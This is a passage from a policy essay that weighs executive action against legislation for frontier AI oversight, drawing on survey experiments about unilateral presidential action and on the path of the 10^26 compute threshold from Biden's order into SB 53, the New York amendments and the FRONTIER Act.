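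Companies that have already complied also have less to gain from repeal. Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and New York's amendments let developers reuse such frameworks. Many large companies had promised in 2024 to publish similar ones, so the laws did not create all of this work. Still, their lawyers and safety staff now have procedures built around the same definitions. Some companies may prefer one permanent national standard over repeal followed by a new round of state bills. In 1985, large contractors defended Johnson's affirmative action rules in much the same way.

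### Whether people object when presidents act alone

The procedural case for a statute is that elected legislators debate it and vote on it. Political scientists have used survey experiments to test whether the public cares if a rule is made this way, and they disagree about the answer.

Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski (2018), in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, ran three experiments with nationally representative samples. They described policies in several areas and randomly varied whether the president achieved them through Congress or by acting alone. The policy was the same either way, so any difference between the groups had to come from the method. People reacted more negatively when the president acted alone, and this effect was largest among those who agreed with his goals. His opponents already disapproved of what he was doing, so the method gave them little more reason to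 rate him lower.

Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner (2017) reached a more skeptical conclusion in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?*, using five experiments to compare the influence of constitutional concerns, party loyalty and views of the policy. They found that Americans did not instinctively reject unilateral action and mainly judged it by whether they supported the president and liked what he was doing.

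The findings are partly compatible, because a president can lose some support by acting alone even if party loyalty matters much more. They differ on whether the public will reliably restrain him. If Reeves and Rogowski are right, a president who bypasses Congress loses some support even among his allies. Christenson and Kriner's results suggest that he loses support only after his opponents publicly object, and that many of his supporters will not care.

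Politicians' reactions to AI oversight fit Christenson and Kriner better, since Republicans objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act but a Republican administration later threatened Anthropic with it. Politicians' reactions may not match the public's, however, and few voters know which statute supports an AI rule. The experiments also concerned presidential action in general, so they cannot show whether people would distinguish a new use of a 1950 law from an ordinary executive order.

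If Congress is deadlocked, a president may have to choose between acting alone and doing nothing. People who would prefer a statute might still prefer an executive order to no rule at all. Public approval would not establish whether an order or a statute is legitimate, since even a popular order can exceed the President's authority.

### Whether executive action leads to statutes or replaces them

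The two routes can work in sequence. A president acts quickly under an old law, officials and companies learn what is practical, and a legislature then turns the useful parts into a statute. The threshold of 10^26 operations seems to have followed this path. Biden used it in October 2023, and State Senator Scott Wiener put it in California's SB 1047 the following February. Newsom vetoed that bill, partly because he thought a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which used the same threshold. New York then adopted the threshold, and Obernolte used it in the FRONTIER Act.

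Other parts of Biden's program have reappeared. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act include summaries of internal risks on a quarterly schedule, like the one BIS proposed in 2024. The June draft would also have given CAISI, which grew out of Biden's AI Safety Institute, a basis in statute.

This shows that Biden's order gave legislators something to copy, but not that it won them any votes. Without the order, Wiener could have chosen another number. California and New York also had Democratic governors and legislatures, while a federal bill needs support from both parties in the Senate. The order may therefore have helped states write laws much more than it helped Congress pass one.

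The opposite theory is that executive action relieves the pressure to legislate. Members of Congress can tell worried voters the government is already dealing with the problem, and companies can cite their cooperation as a reason to wait. Congress passed no law on frontier AI safety while Biden's order was in force, which fits the theory. But it has also passed none in the 22 months since Trump revoked the order, so deadlock is a simpler explanation. California's legislature also passed SB 1047 while the order was in force, which suggests that federal reporting had not satisfied legislators there.

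Coercive action may create more demand for a statute than a confidential survey does. After the June letter, Anthropic asked for a process set by law, and Democratic senators asked for legislation. The Institute for Law & AI thought the incident showed the need for a transparent and legally sound federal system. It called the Great American AI Act the best attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced less than six weeks after the letter, would explicitly authorize the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model and would limit his use of other laws to do so.

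Yet the way the June dispute ended also made a statute seem less urgent, because Anthropic got its models back quickly and the administration soon had a voluntary testing framework. By late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a measure on AI's electricity costs as the only action Congress could plausibly take before the November elections.

A president who can already restrict models by letter also has less reason to sign a law that would require him to explain his decisions. Congress may have to offer him a new power in exchange. The FRONTIER Act does this to some extent, because an emergency order under it could cover Americans' use of a model, which export control law was not designed to do. But the Remote Access Security Act would expand his power over foreign users without imposing similar limits on him.
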